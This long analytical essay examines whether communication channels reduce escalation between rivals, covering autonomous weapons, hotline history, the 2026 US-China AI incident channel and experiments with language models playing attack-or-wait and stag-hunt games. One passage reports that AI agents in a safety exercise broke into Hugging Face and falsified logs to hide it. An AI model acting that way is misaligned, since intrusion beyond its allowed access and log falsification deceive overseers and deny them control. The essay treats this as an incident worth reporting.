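A message helps only if the other side reads it before acting. If each message takes two seconds to send and read, ten confirmations use up the twenty seconds that B's system has at the shoal. Messages on the line between Moscow and Washington could take longer, because ballistic missiles needed 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

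Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons will leave no time for human decisions, because militaries want to react faster than their rivals and waiting for a human slows them down. Two drone swarms close to each other would have to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, perhaps by firing before they lost the chance. Those signs could be false, for example if a sensor mistook sunlight for a rocket flame. Altmann and Sauer add that rival militaries can't test in advance how their swarms will interact.

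They point to Cold War false alarms that people had time to double-check and recognize as mistakes, including one in which someone accidentally fed training tapes into a warning system. They also give two examples of what algorithms can do when nobody is checking. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the crash.

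Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security calls the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash a "flash war". He told 80,000 Hours that interactions could become so fast that they escalate in ways people struggle to control. Battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading during a crash, as Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out.

The two civilian examples show that fast reactions can run out of control, but they are weak evidence about fast communication. The pricing programs reacted to each other's prices and could not explain them. Nobody has shown that they would have behaved the same way if they could have exchanged reasons.

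Faster communication could also reduce the risk of escalation. A's system could send its planned route, its weather data and a fault report in a fraction of a second, and B's system could compare them with its own sensors almost as quickly. If one exchange took half a second, B's system could get answers to forty questions in its twenty seconds, while two officers would barely have time to start a phone call. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that detecting a missile launch faster could give a leader more time to think and reduce the pressure to strike first on a false warning. He also warns that the speed of war pushes people towards snap judgements, and that people who trust a good detection system too little may miss false alarms it could have caught.

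Both arguments can be right, depending on what sets the deadline. At the shoal, the drones' distance and speed give B's system twenty seconds, and faster computers don't shorten that. Faster messages help there, provided B's system waits until the last safe moment instead of firing as soon as it can. In a cyberattack, or between swarms already within range of each other, there may be almost no flight time. The side that computes faster can act before its rival has read a message, and speeding up the messages speeds up the attacks too.

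### Pausing together

Altmann and Sauer want a ban on autonomous weapons that make life-and-death decisions. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic, according to his interviewer Rodriguez's summary, and regards circuit breakers as vital. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also considers the circuit breakers that stock markets adopted after the flash crash a promising model for military AI.

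Altmann and Sauer note that rival states have no authority above them that can stop everyone at once, as a stock exchange can. If A's system pauses and B's doesn't, A's patrol is exposed. Each side therefore wants to pause only if the other will, which is the problem in the electronic mail game. A jointly run circuit breaker that sent both systems the same signal would act like the mediator in that game, but both states would have to trust whoever ran it.

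Rules agreed in advance could reduce the need for messages during an encounter. The US-Russia Incidents at Sea agreement already restricts dangerous manoeuvres, but CNAS describes one that it did not cover. A Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft, which would have broken the agreement if the aircraft had had a crew. CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about such encounters between American and Chinese machines. Breaking Defense reported the conclusion that Washington should lead in writing rules for avoiding collisions. If both systems knew that a drone on a detour must stay five kilometres away, B's system could check the distance without waiting for an explanation.

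### RAND's game with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report, used a wargame to explore how automated forces might change a crisis. In its future scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against a China that dominated East Asia, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

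The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published an account of the moves later that year. Japan and the United States held a large exercise near the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy as a show of strength. China only watched. Then China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side couldn't understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

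China moved on to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. It may have considered this low-risk because nobody had died. But Japan and the United States decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. Wong recalls that the first human deaths changed the course of the game. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

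RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. But speed had little to do with the clearest misreading. A blockade leaves time for phone calls, and the Americans still didn't know what the destroyer was meant to signal. An explanation from China might have helped, but only if Chinese commanders understood why their AI had chosen the move.

RAND's players used their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve, but Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one. A rival may not notice such a signal unless someone announces it, and a bluffer could make the same announcement. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, a conciliatory message could arrive in time and still have no effect.

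A single game is weak evidence for any of this. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and encourage players to act more than they would in reality. RAND called its study exploratory, and the game did not compare play with and without a channel. The wider research is also divided on whether automated platforms increase escalation. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics Conflict Escalation* contrasts one study that left the effect unclear with another that predicted escalation but offered no real cases.

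The game does suggest why states might not leave time for messages even if they could. According to the Sasakawa account, RAND considers escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, which was mostly how the American and Japanese side operated. China relied more on AI for decisions and had more people in the line of fire, which RAND considers more dangerous. But the Americans and Japanese, who were slower and more cautious, lost the initiative, and China largely determined when the conflict escalated. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, anticipated this pressure in 2016. In remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, he said that the United States did not intend to let machines make lethal decisions, but that a rival more willing to do so might force it to reconsider.

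## What have hotlines between rival states achieved?

In RAND's game, an explanation from the Chinese side might have kept the Americans from misreading a blockade. Rival governments have had direct lines to send such explanations since 1963. Because these lines connect leaders, officers or duty staff rather than AI systems, their record is evidence of how people use direct contact with an enemy and how often they choose not to use it.

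### The Moscow-Washington link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, official messages between Washington and Moscow typically took six hours to arrive. American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first offered a settlement. Before they had drafted a reply, a tougher letter arrived demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled in his memoirs that a Western Union messenger collected the embassy's coded telegrams by bicycle. When Khrushchev accepted a deal, he had Radio Moscow broadcast his answer to save time.

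A faster line between Washington and Moscow could have helped in the last days of the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy had two letters from Khrushchev with different terms and no quick way to ask which one stood. It seems doubtful that faster communication could have averted the crisis, as White House advisers came to think, because Khrushchev had sent the missiles to Cuba in secret and Soviet officials had lied about them.

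The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 and had the link working by the end of August. Thomas Schelling was among those who had proposed it, although he thought that being unreachable could protect the target of a threat. The link has never carried speech, although films show it as a red telephone. Its planners chose text because a listener might misinterpret spoken words. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated the messages. Text also gave the recipient time to consult advisers and left both sides with the same record.

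The planners also had to protect the messages without exposing either side's more sensitive encryption methods. Each side therefore encrypted its texts with keys that it used only once and delivered through its embassy. Rival AI systems would need a similar way to verify that a message came from the other side's command.

Operators tested the link every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. The American staff avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* in case the Soviets took a story about a bear as a comment on Russia. Even so, a Soviet diplomat asked the meaning of the first test message, a sentence about a quick brown fox that contains every letter of the alphabet. A Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident, so the two sides kept a backup radio line.

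For its first eight years, the link's only agreed purpose was communication in emergencies. In September 1971, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could increase the risk of war.

### What leaders sent in 1967, 1973 and 1979

The first crisis message came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote that Moscow would work for a ceasefire and hoped that Washington would too. The line ended at the Pentagon, so the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had to have it extended to the White House before President Johnson could answer.

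The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. Johnson sent the most useful one after Israel attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, on 8 June. An American carrier was sending aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet or Egyptian commanders could have mistaken them for the start of an intervention. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft would only investigate and asked him to inform the right people. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

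This resembles the storm story at the shoal, because Johnson explained an ambiguous movement before anyone had to react to it. Kosygin couldn't verify Johnson's intentions either, but he could soon see whether the aircraft turned back, and he had hours to wait rather than twenty seconds.

Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin used the line to threaten that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington during the war, checked the Russian text to confirm that it mentioned military action. Johnson answered mildly that Washington was pressing Israel to stop. He also ordered the US Sixth Fleet to move closer to Syria, knowing that Soviet ships were watching it.

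The fighting ended that day. Kosygin's threat probably made Washington press Israel harder, although Israel had already captured the Golan Heights and had less reason to keep fighting. The threat also set off a naval movement that a nervous Soviet commander could have misread. This exchange is hard to count simply as a success or a failure for the hotline.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. After a ceasefire broke down, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained over the hotline about Israeli violations. President Nixon replied on the same line, but the fighting went on. Brezhnev sent the most alarming message of the crisis outside the hotline. On the evening of 24 October, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, telephoned the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and read him a letter in which Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers send troops together to enforce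 the ceasefire. Brezhnev added that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider acting alone.

Kissinger and other officials read Brezhnev's letter as an ultimatum. They met without Nixon, who had gone to bed, and before midnight they raised the alert level of American forces around the world. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked for the Politburo during the crisis, writes in *Inside the Kremlin during the Yom Kippur War* (1995) that the Soviet leaders had not decided to send troops and were baffled by the alert. Brezhnev chose not to answer it with an alert of his own. Meanwhile the Americans pressed Israel to let supplies through to an Egyptian army it had surrounded, so Brezhnev got some of what he wanted from the letter, but it also led to the most serious nuclear alert since 1962.

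After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to tell Brezhnev that the invasion threatened peace and could damage relations for a long time. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter said publicly that this was obviously false, because Soviet forces had just overthrown the Afghan president, who was killed. Brezhnev had already made his decision, and there was no misunderstanding for the hotline to correct. His lie seems to have made things worse, since Carter said the episode had drastically changed his opinion of the Soviets.

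The most effective messages in these cases explained a movement already under way. The threats also got a response, but partly by leading the other side to ready its forces.

### When the answer is a denial

In 2015 American and Russian officers set up a line to keep their forces apart in Syria. They mostly used it for routine matters, such as where each side's aircraft would fly. In February 2018 several hundred fighters loyal to the Syrian government, among them Russian mercenaries, advanced on a base in eastern Syria that held American troops. The Americans used the line to call the Russian officers, who said the fighters were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the fighters, though estimates of the number vary widely.

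The denial left the mercenaries unprotected, but it also let both governments avoid treating the battle as a clash between the United States and Russia. Moscow may have preferred this to admitting responsibility. A state could disown an AI-controlled drone just as easily by blaming a malfunction or an unauthorised operator. A rival would then feel freer to destroy the drone, and the state would have less reason to retaliate.

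### Unused and disconnected lines

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between senior army officers since the war of 1971. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan and killed nobody. A hotline ought to be most useful in this kind of accident, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan and publicly admitted the error only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. It had seen a single missile heading towards nothing important, and the two countries weren't in a crisis at the time.

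A more dangerous message came from an impostor during the crisis that followed the Mumbai attacks of November 2008. Pretending to be India's foreign minister, he phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called the real minister, who denied having made any threat. The impostor resembled the provocateur in Baliga and Sjöström's model, except that he needed no inside knowledge, only a way to reach the president without having his identity checked.

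The army line has had successes. In February 2021 the two armies used it to announce that they would again respect the ceasefire in Kashmir, and firing across the line of control fell sharply. In May 2025, after India had struck targets in Pakistan, an Indian general said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and warned of a severe response. Three days later the Pakistani officer called back, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop. The officers' call set the time of the ceasefire, but it probably wasn't why the two sides wanted one.

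North and South Korea opened their first direct telephone line in 1971. The North has since cut or ignored the lines many times, usually to protest against something the South had done. In June 2020 it cut them over leaflets that activists had sent across the border, and a week later it blew up the joint liaison office. It restored the lines in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later because of a US-South Korean military exercise, and began answering again in October. It stopped again in April 2023. During an earlier break, South Korean officials passed on messages by megaphone at the border.

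China has often declined to talk when American leaders most wanted to. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for about a week. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for about twelve hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

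The best-known break in contact came in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, says China responded by suspending the hotline. But China's foreign ministry announced at the time that it was cancelling talks between regional commanders, annual defence talks and meetings on safety at sea. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore contact, but according to UA.News they then made little use of it.

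Not every US-China call has failed. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared a US attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. He later told the Senate that he had wanted to calm the situation. Of the calls on record, these come about as close as any to the stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. But nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether its members believed him or what they would have done without the calls.

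### Why a state may refuse to answer

A state can protest by refusing a call, which the other side will certainly notice, without moving ships or killing anyone. Refusing may also be useful in bargaining, because a state that knows its rival values the line can ask for something in return for restoring it. North Korea has used its lines in this way. Its refusals can't be read as a sign that it is preparing for war, because it has refused calls several times since 1971 and no war has followed.

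Another reason is that making encounters safer may lead to more of them. Chinese strategists have compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage reckless drivers to speed. They want American ships and aircraft to stay away from China's coast, and think fear of an accident helps keep them away.

A hotline can make shootings more common if it leads A to send more patrols. Suppose each patrol A sends to the shoal has a 2% chance of ending in shooting without a hotline and a 1% chance with one. If A sends ten patrols a year without the hotline and 25 with it, the average number of shootings rises from 0.2 to 0.25 a year. If A sent fewer than twenty with the hotline, shootings would become less common, but B might still object because it resents the patrols themselves. The argument depends on how much a hotline affects the number of patrols A sends, and the record offers little evidence on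 that. American patrols near China continued when the channels were closed.

Sometimes the person who should answer doesn't know what to say. An officer may need approval from political leaders who have not yet settled on a story. Anything he says before then might contradict the official version or reveal that he knew of the operation. His silence looks hostile to the other state, though it may only mean that the leaders are still deciding what to say.

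An AI system could acknowledge a message immediately, at any hour, which would remove the delay but not a government's motives for staying silent. A government that wanted to keep its options open could instruct the system not to answer, or to send a polite reply with no substance.

### What the record can prove

Successful uses of a hotline are weak evidence that hotlines work, because leaders choose when to use them. Suppose two rivals go through 100 crises. In 40, both leaders already want to stop, so they use the hotline, and 36 of these crises end without fighting. In the other 60, at least one leader doesn't want to stop, nobody uses the hotline, and 30 end without fighting. The crises in which they used the hotline then end peacefully 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest, even if no message changed anyone's mind. If leaders instead saved the hotline for the worst crises,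 those crises could end in fighting more often than the others even if the hotline helped.

Comparing the years before and after a hotline opened has a similar problem. Washington and Moscow built theirs because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and that fear was itself a reason to be more careful. The crisis ended peacefully without a hotline. India's stray missile also caused no war, although nobody used the hotline.

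Most research on hotlines consists of histories and case studies, such as Steven Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2021). Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon argue in *Trusting Through the Moscow-Washington Hotline* (2020) that the link contributed to crisis stability through trust between the two sides. Such studies can trace who read a message and what they did next, but they can't show how often crises would have gone worse without a hotline. Showing that would require comparing many pairs of rivals and adjusting for differences between those that install a hotline and those that don't, which no well-known study has done.

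There is better evidence on whether leaders pay attention to private messages. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min statistically analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They compared Soviet actions, public statements and private statements with the White House's assessments of how determined Moscow was. Actions affected those assessments most, and private statements affected them more than public ones did. Katagiri and Min attribute the difference between private and public statements to the amount of noise in public rhetoric.

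This gives some support to direct lines and is some evidence against the view that only a public vow can be credible. But the study measures what the White House believed, not whether those beliefs were correct, and it covers one crisis between two governments that had watched each other closely for years. Its findings also fit the events of June 1967, when Johnson answered Kosygin's threat with a letter and relied on the fleet to show he was serious.

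### Talking to gain time

Rivals may keep talking while they prepare to fight on. The broadest evidence of this comes from wars already under way. Min's *Talking While Fighting* (2020) records, day by day, when the two sides negotiated in every war between states since 1816. Since 1945 they have negotiated more often, but talks have become a much weaker sign that a war is about to end. Min attributes the change to outside pressure for peace, especially from alliances and the fear of nuclear war. A government under such pressure may negotiate to satisfy its allies while it still hopes to win.

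Min argues in *Words of War* (2025) that states also use negotiations to help them fight. A losing side can propose talks to slow its opponent down, regroup and rearm, and a side that wants to keep fighting can blame the other when the talks fail. During the first truce of the 1948 Arab-Israeli war, Israel brought in weapons from Czechoslovakia and was considerably stronger when fighting resumed four weeks later. In Korea, fighting continued through two years of armistice talks, and nearly half of all American casualties came after the talks began.

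Negotiating did not necessarily make those wars longer. States may have been more willing to negotiate in wars that were going to be long anyway, and most wars eventually end with some kind of agreement. But an offer to talk carries less information if a side that only needs time would make it too. At the shoal, A's storm story comes with a request that B's system wait ninety seconds, which may be all the time an attacker needs. B can reduce this risk by agreeing to pause only if both sides hold their positions, so that A gains no advantage from the wait.

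### The AI incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China agreed to set up the newest hotline between rivals after their Washington summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two governments describing it in almost the same words. The White House text refers to a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, contains the same two commitments and no further detail.

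The difference in names may have practical effects. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House said both leaders had chosen the new term, "super intelligence", for the technologies the arrangement covers. China kept its own term. If American officials reserved "super intelligence" for the most advanced models, China might count a failure in an ordinary military program as an incident when the United States did not.

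In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the alerts would concern a government's own models. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not mention these items.

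As Bessent describes it, the channel is mainly for governments to admit their own accidents. Such an admission could be believable because it embarrasses the government making it and because the other side can often check whether its computers were attacked. But the embarrassment also gives a government a reason to keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out, as India may have done for two days in 2022. A government that had ordered an attack would also have a strong reason to report it as an accident.

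After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Such an agreement would go well beyond the human control over the use of nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. But "involved" could describe an officer who studies a recommendation for an hour or one who approves it in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

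### What counts as an incident, and who answers?

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be higher, at something like an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

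Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the affected side may not know which it is facing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He still considers the channel a step in the right direction.

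The incidents of 2026 suggest how hard this could be. During a safety exercise, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and according to VOA they tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A government can't report an incident that the company's staff haven't yet discovered. Triolo therefore thinks that both governments first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, a warning could arrive long after engineers in the other country had found the intruder and drawn their own conclusions.

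The staffing of the line is also undecided. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. Sisson adds that both leaders should quickly be told of any incident that affects nuclear command systems. McNamara's difficulty in 1967 and a false alarm in January 1995 suggest that the process for alerting leaders should be tested in advance. Norway had told Russia weeks before the 1995 alarm that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated while they tried to identify the rocket.

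An earlier attempt at AI talks went badly partly because of who took part. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. The channel did not continue after the US administration changed, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes its end mainly to how it was staffed.

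Even a perfectly staffed line would need a procedure for responding to alerts. EconoTimes found no public account of what either side should do after receiving one. The recipient could demand logs, ask the sender to shut the model down, or retaliate against the computers running it. A sender that expected retaliation would have little reason to report. Triolo thinks the line could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

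The channel could still work despite these gaps. Washington and Moscow ran their hotline for eight years before they agreed on which nuclear accidents to report. But they could usually recognize a missile, while officials may need days to establish that an AI agent caused a break-in, whose agent it was and whether anyone had given it orders.

### The meetings of November 2026

The Chinese government counts an exchange in September as the first AI dialogue. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the exchange took place within the two countries' trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Putting trade officials in charge gives the dialogue powerful backers, but it also means that the next dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt work on AI safety.

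It isn't clear whether the next round of the US-China AI dialogue happened. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month. He wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published a result. The Shenzhen summit, held a week before the planned date, produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account of the summit said only that the two sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI.

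The two militaries were holding their own talks. In September, China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon said the group had discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but gave no details of any agreement.

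Reports disagree about whether the group was new. UA.News calls the meeting the group's first, while a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, cited by Global Times (2026), called it the fourth. Both may be right, because UA.News also describes it as the first since the September announcement. If it was the fourth, the militaries had been working on crisis communication before the summit, and the leaders' agreement sped up existing work.

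Later in the month, officers from both sides met in Shanghai under an older agreement on safety at sea, one of the forums that China had closed in 2022. Global Times reports that they reviewed how well their forces were following the rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. These talks are the closest to the situation at the shoal, but public accounts of them do not mention uncrewed craft, and every channel under discussion would have people at both ends.

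### Rules for incidents and sturdier lines

Some analysts want states to agree in advance on how autonomous craft should behave. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre modelled one such proposal, Horowitz's Autonomous Incidents Agreement, on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the American and Soviet navies. The 1972 agreement limited dangerous manoeuvres, gave ships a set of signals, and required the two navies to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. The navies kept meeting even when relations between their governments were poor.

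A version for AI systems could settle how a drone announces a detour, how far it must then stay from a rival's patrol and whom the owner contacts if it breaks the rule. The yearly review might be the most valuable part, because officers could compare the two systems' records and find out, outside a crisis, which movements each side had misread. The main obstacle is that honest answers would reveal how the systems make decisions, which a rival could use to provoke or evade them.

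The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues made their case for regular talks between Washington and Beijing, is trying to build a global communications system that leaders could use to prevent a conflict or stop one from growing. The project, called CATALINK, is meant to keep a simple, secure link working when an attack has knocked out ordinary networks, and to connect many governments instead of a single pair. Such a system would have been useful in 1962, as it would be in any war in which both sides attack each other's satellites and cables.

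Broken equipment explains few of the failures since then, however. India had a working line to Pakistan in 2022, and North Korea could have answered the South's calls. A sturdier link also wouldn't show whether a warning about a runaway AI agent was true. To check that, the two governments would need evidence both could examine, such as logs the sender can't alter, and they would have to agree before an incident on how to share it.

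## Do language models fight less when they can talk?

Researchers can run the same simulated encounter many times with and without messages, which is impossible with a real crisis. Several groups have done this with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In most of these experiments, the models cooperated more when they could exchange messages, but it is less clear that the content of the messages was the reason.

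### The attack-or-wait game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a game that resembles the encounter at the shoal. Two copies of the same model play for up to ten periods. In each period, both simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt (the text that instructs the model) ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma. The models are not told how many periods there will be.

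This uncertainty gives the models a reason to hold back. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, a surprise attack earns 4 once, while two peaceful periods earn 6. A model that expects its rival to stay peaceful for a while therefore does better by holding back. This makes the game closer to a stag hunt than it looks, so reassurance could help.

Chupilkin ran 20 games per model without a channel and 20 in which the models could write messages in a public log. The table shows how many games ended in war, meaning that at least one side attacked:

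| Model | No channel | Public log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 15 | 6 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| All 80 games | 52 | 34 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from Gemini and GPT-5 Mini. Sonnet had no wars even without the log, and GPT-5 attacked almost as often with the log as without it. GPT-5 used the log inventively, proposing in one game that each side announce any attack one period in advance. But almost half of its messages openly argued for attacking.

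### Why one-sided attacks did not become rarer

The log reduced only one kind of war:

| Outcome | No channel | Public log |
|---|---|---|
| Both held throughout | 28 | 46 |
| One side attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Both attacked | 27 | 7 |

Chupilkin concludes that communication seems especially effective against mutual first strikes. A simpler explanation is that communication makes each model less likely to attack. Suppose each model attacks with a probability of 70%, independently of the other. Both then attack 49% of the time, and exactly one attacks 42% of the time. If the probability falls to 30%, both attack only 9% of the time, but exactly one still attacks 42% of the time, because a model that attacks is now more likely to face one that doesn't.

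The same calculation, applied to each model's war rate, predicts about 26 mutual and 26 one-sided wars without the log, and about 12 mutual and 22 one-sided wars with it. The actual split with the log is more uneven, but with only 34 wars the difference could be due to chance. The models may have become less aggressive without coordinating.

Holding back was safer with the log. Excluding Sonnet, which never attacked in these two conditions, 41 players held throughout their games without the log, and their rivals attacked 25 of them (61%). With the log, 79 players held throughout, and their rivals attacked 27 (34%). In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, one-sided attacks occur only because the two sides can talk.

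### Most wars began before anyone had read a message

According to Chupilkin, a message becomes visible to the other side only in the following period. Yet 33 of the 34 wars in the games with a log began in period 1, when the log was still empty. Of the games that stayed peaceful through period 1, one of the 47 with a log and one of the 29 without it later ended in war, so there was almost no fighting left to prevent once the models had messages to read.

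The difference must therefore have arisen before the first message arrived. The models may have expected to coordinate later, which would give them more reason to keep the game going. That would be a real benefit of having a channel, and the opposite of what happens in Meirowitz and colleagues' model, where states arm because they expect talks. Alternatively, the mention of public messages may have made the models more cooperative because talking and cooperation go together in the texts they learned from. If so, a prompt with a more hostile tone might remove the benefit.

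The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question. Chupilkin classified 14% of the entries as about trust or signalling when there was a log, and 5% when there wasn't. But a game that stays peaceful for ten periods produces twenty entries and one that ends in period 1 produces two, so the percentages mostly describe games that were already going well.

The baseline prompt, printed in Chupilkin's annex, asks every model for an action, a message and its reasoning, even in games without a channel. It doesn't mention that the other side will never see the message, so some models in those games may have responded as if the other side would read it. The prompt also lists the action before the message, so the models are less likely to have held back to keep a promise they had just written, though they could still have planned both before answering.

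An experiment with five versions of the game could separate these explanations:

| What each model has before its first choice | What fewer attacks than in the row above would show |
|---|---|
| No log and no message field | – |
| A public log that records only moves | Mentioning a public log is enough |
| A channel that opens after the first choice | Expecting to talk matters |
| A message from an unrelated game, presented as the rival's | Receiving a message matters |
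| The rival's own message | What this particular rival wrote matters |

Chupilkin's treatment corresponds to the third row. A channel between two real systems would have to work in the last row to help in the storm story, because B's system needs information about these drones on this occasion.

In another of Chupilkin's treatments, one sentence in the prompt stated that there would be exactly ten periods, and all 80 games ended in war, including all 20 of Sonnet's. That sentence changed the incentives, because a known final period removes the reason to hold back at the end, and the models could reason backwards from there. Rivals who believe that a crisis is their last encounter would be in a similar position. Chupilkin did not test whether messages would have helped in this version.

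### Telling the models about the channel

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of a channel from the effect of its description. Four different models play a stag hunt for five rounds. Each earns 10 if all four hunt the stag, 3 if it hunts a hare, whatever the others do, and nothing if it hunts the stag and any other model does not. Before choosing, each model broadcasts a single word. An earlier study of the same game, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), found that one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

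El Mir and colleagues restricted who could see whose word. They explained the arrangement to some groups and not to others. All four models hunted the stag in the following shares of rounds:

| Who sees the words | Models know the arrangement | Models do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Each sees two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| One central model sees all, the rest see only its word | 0% | 80% |

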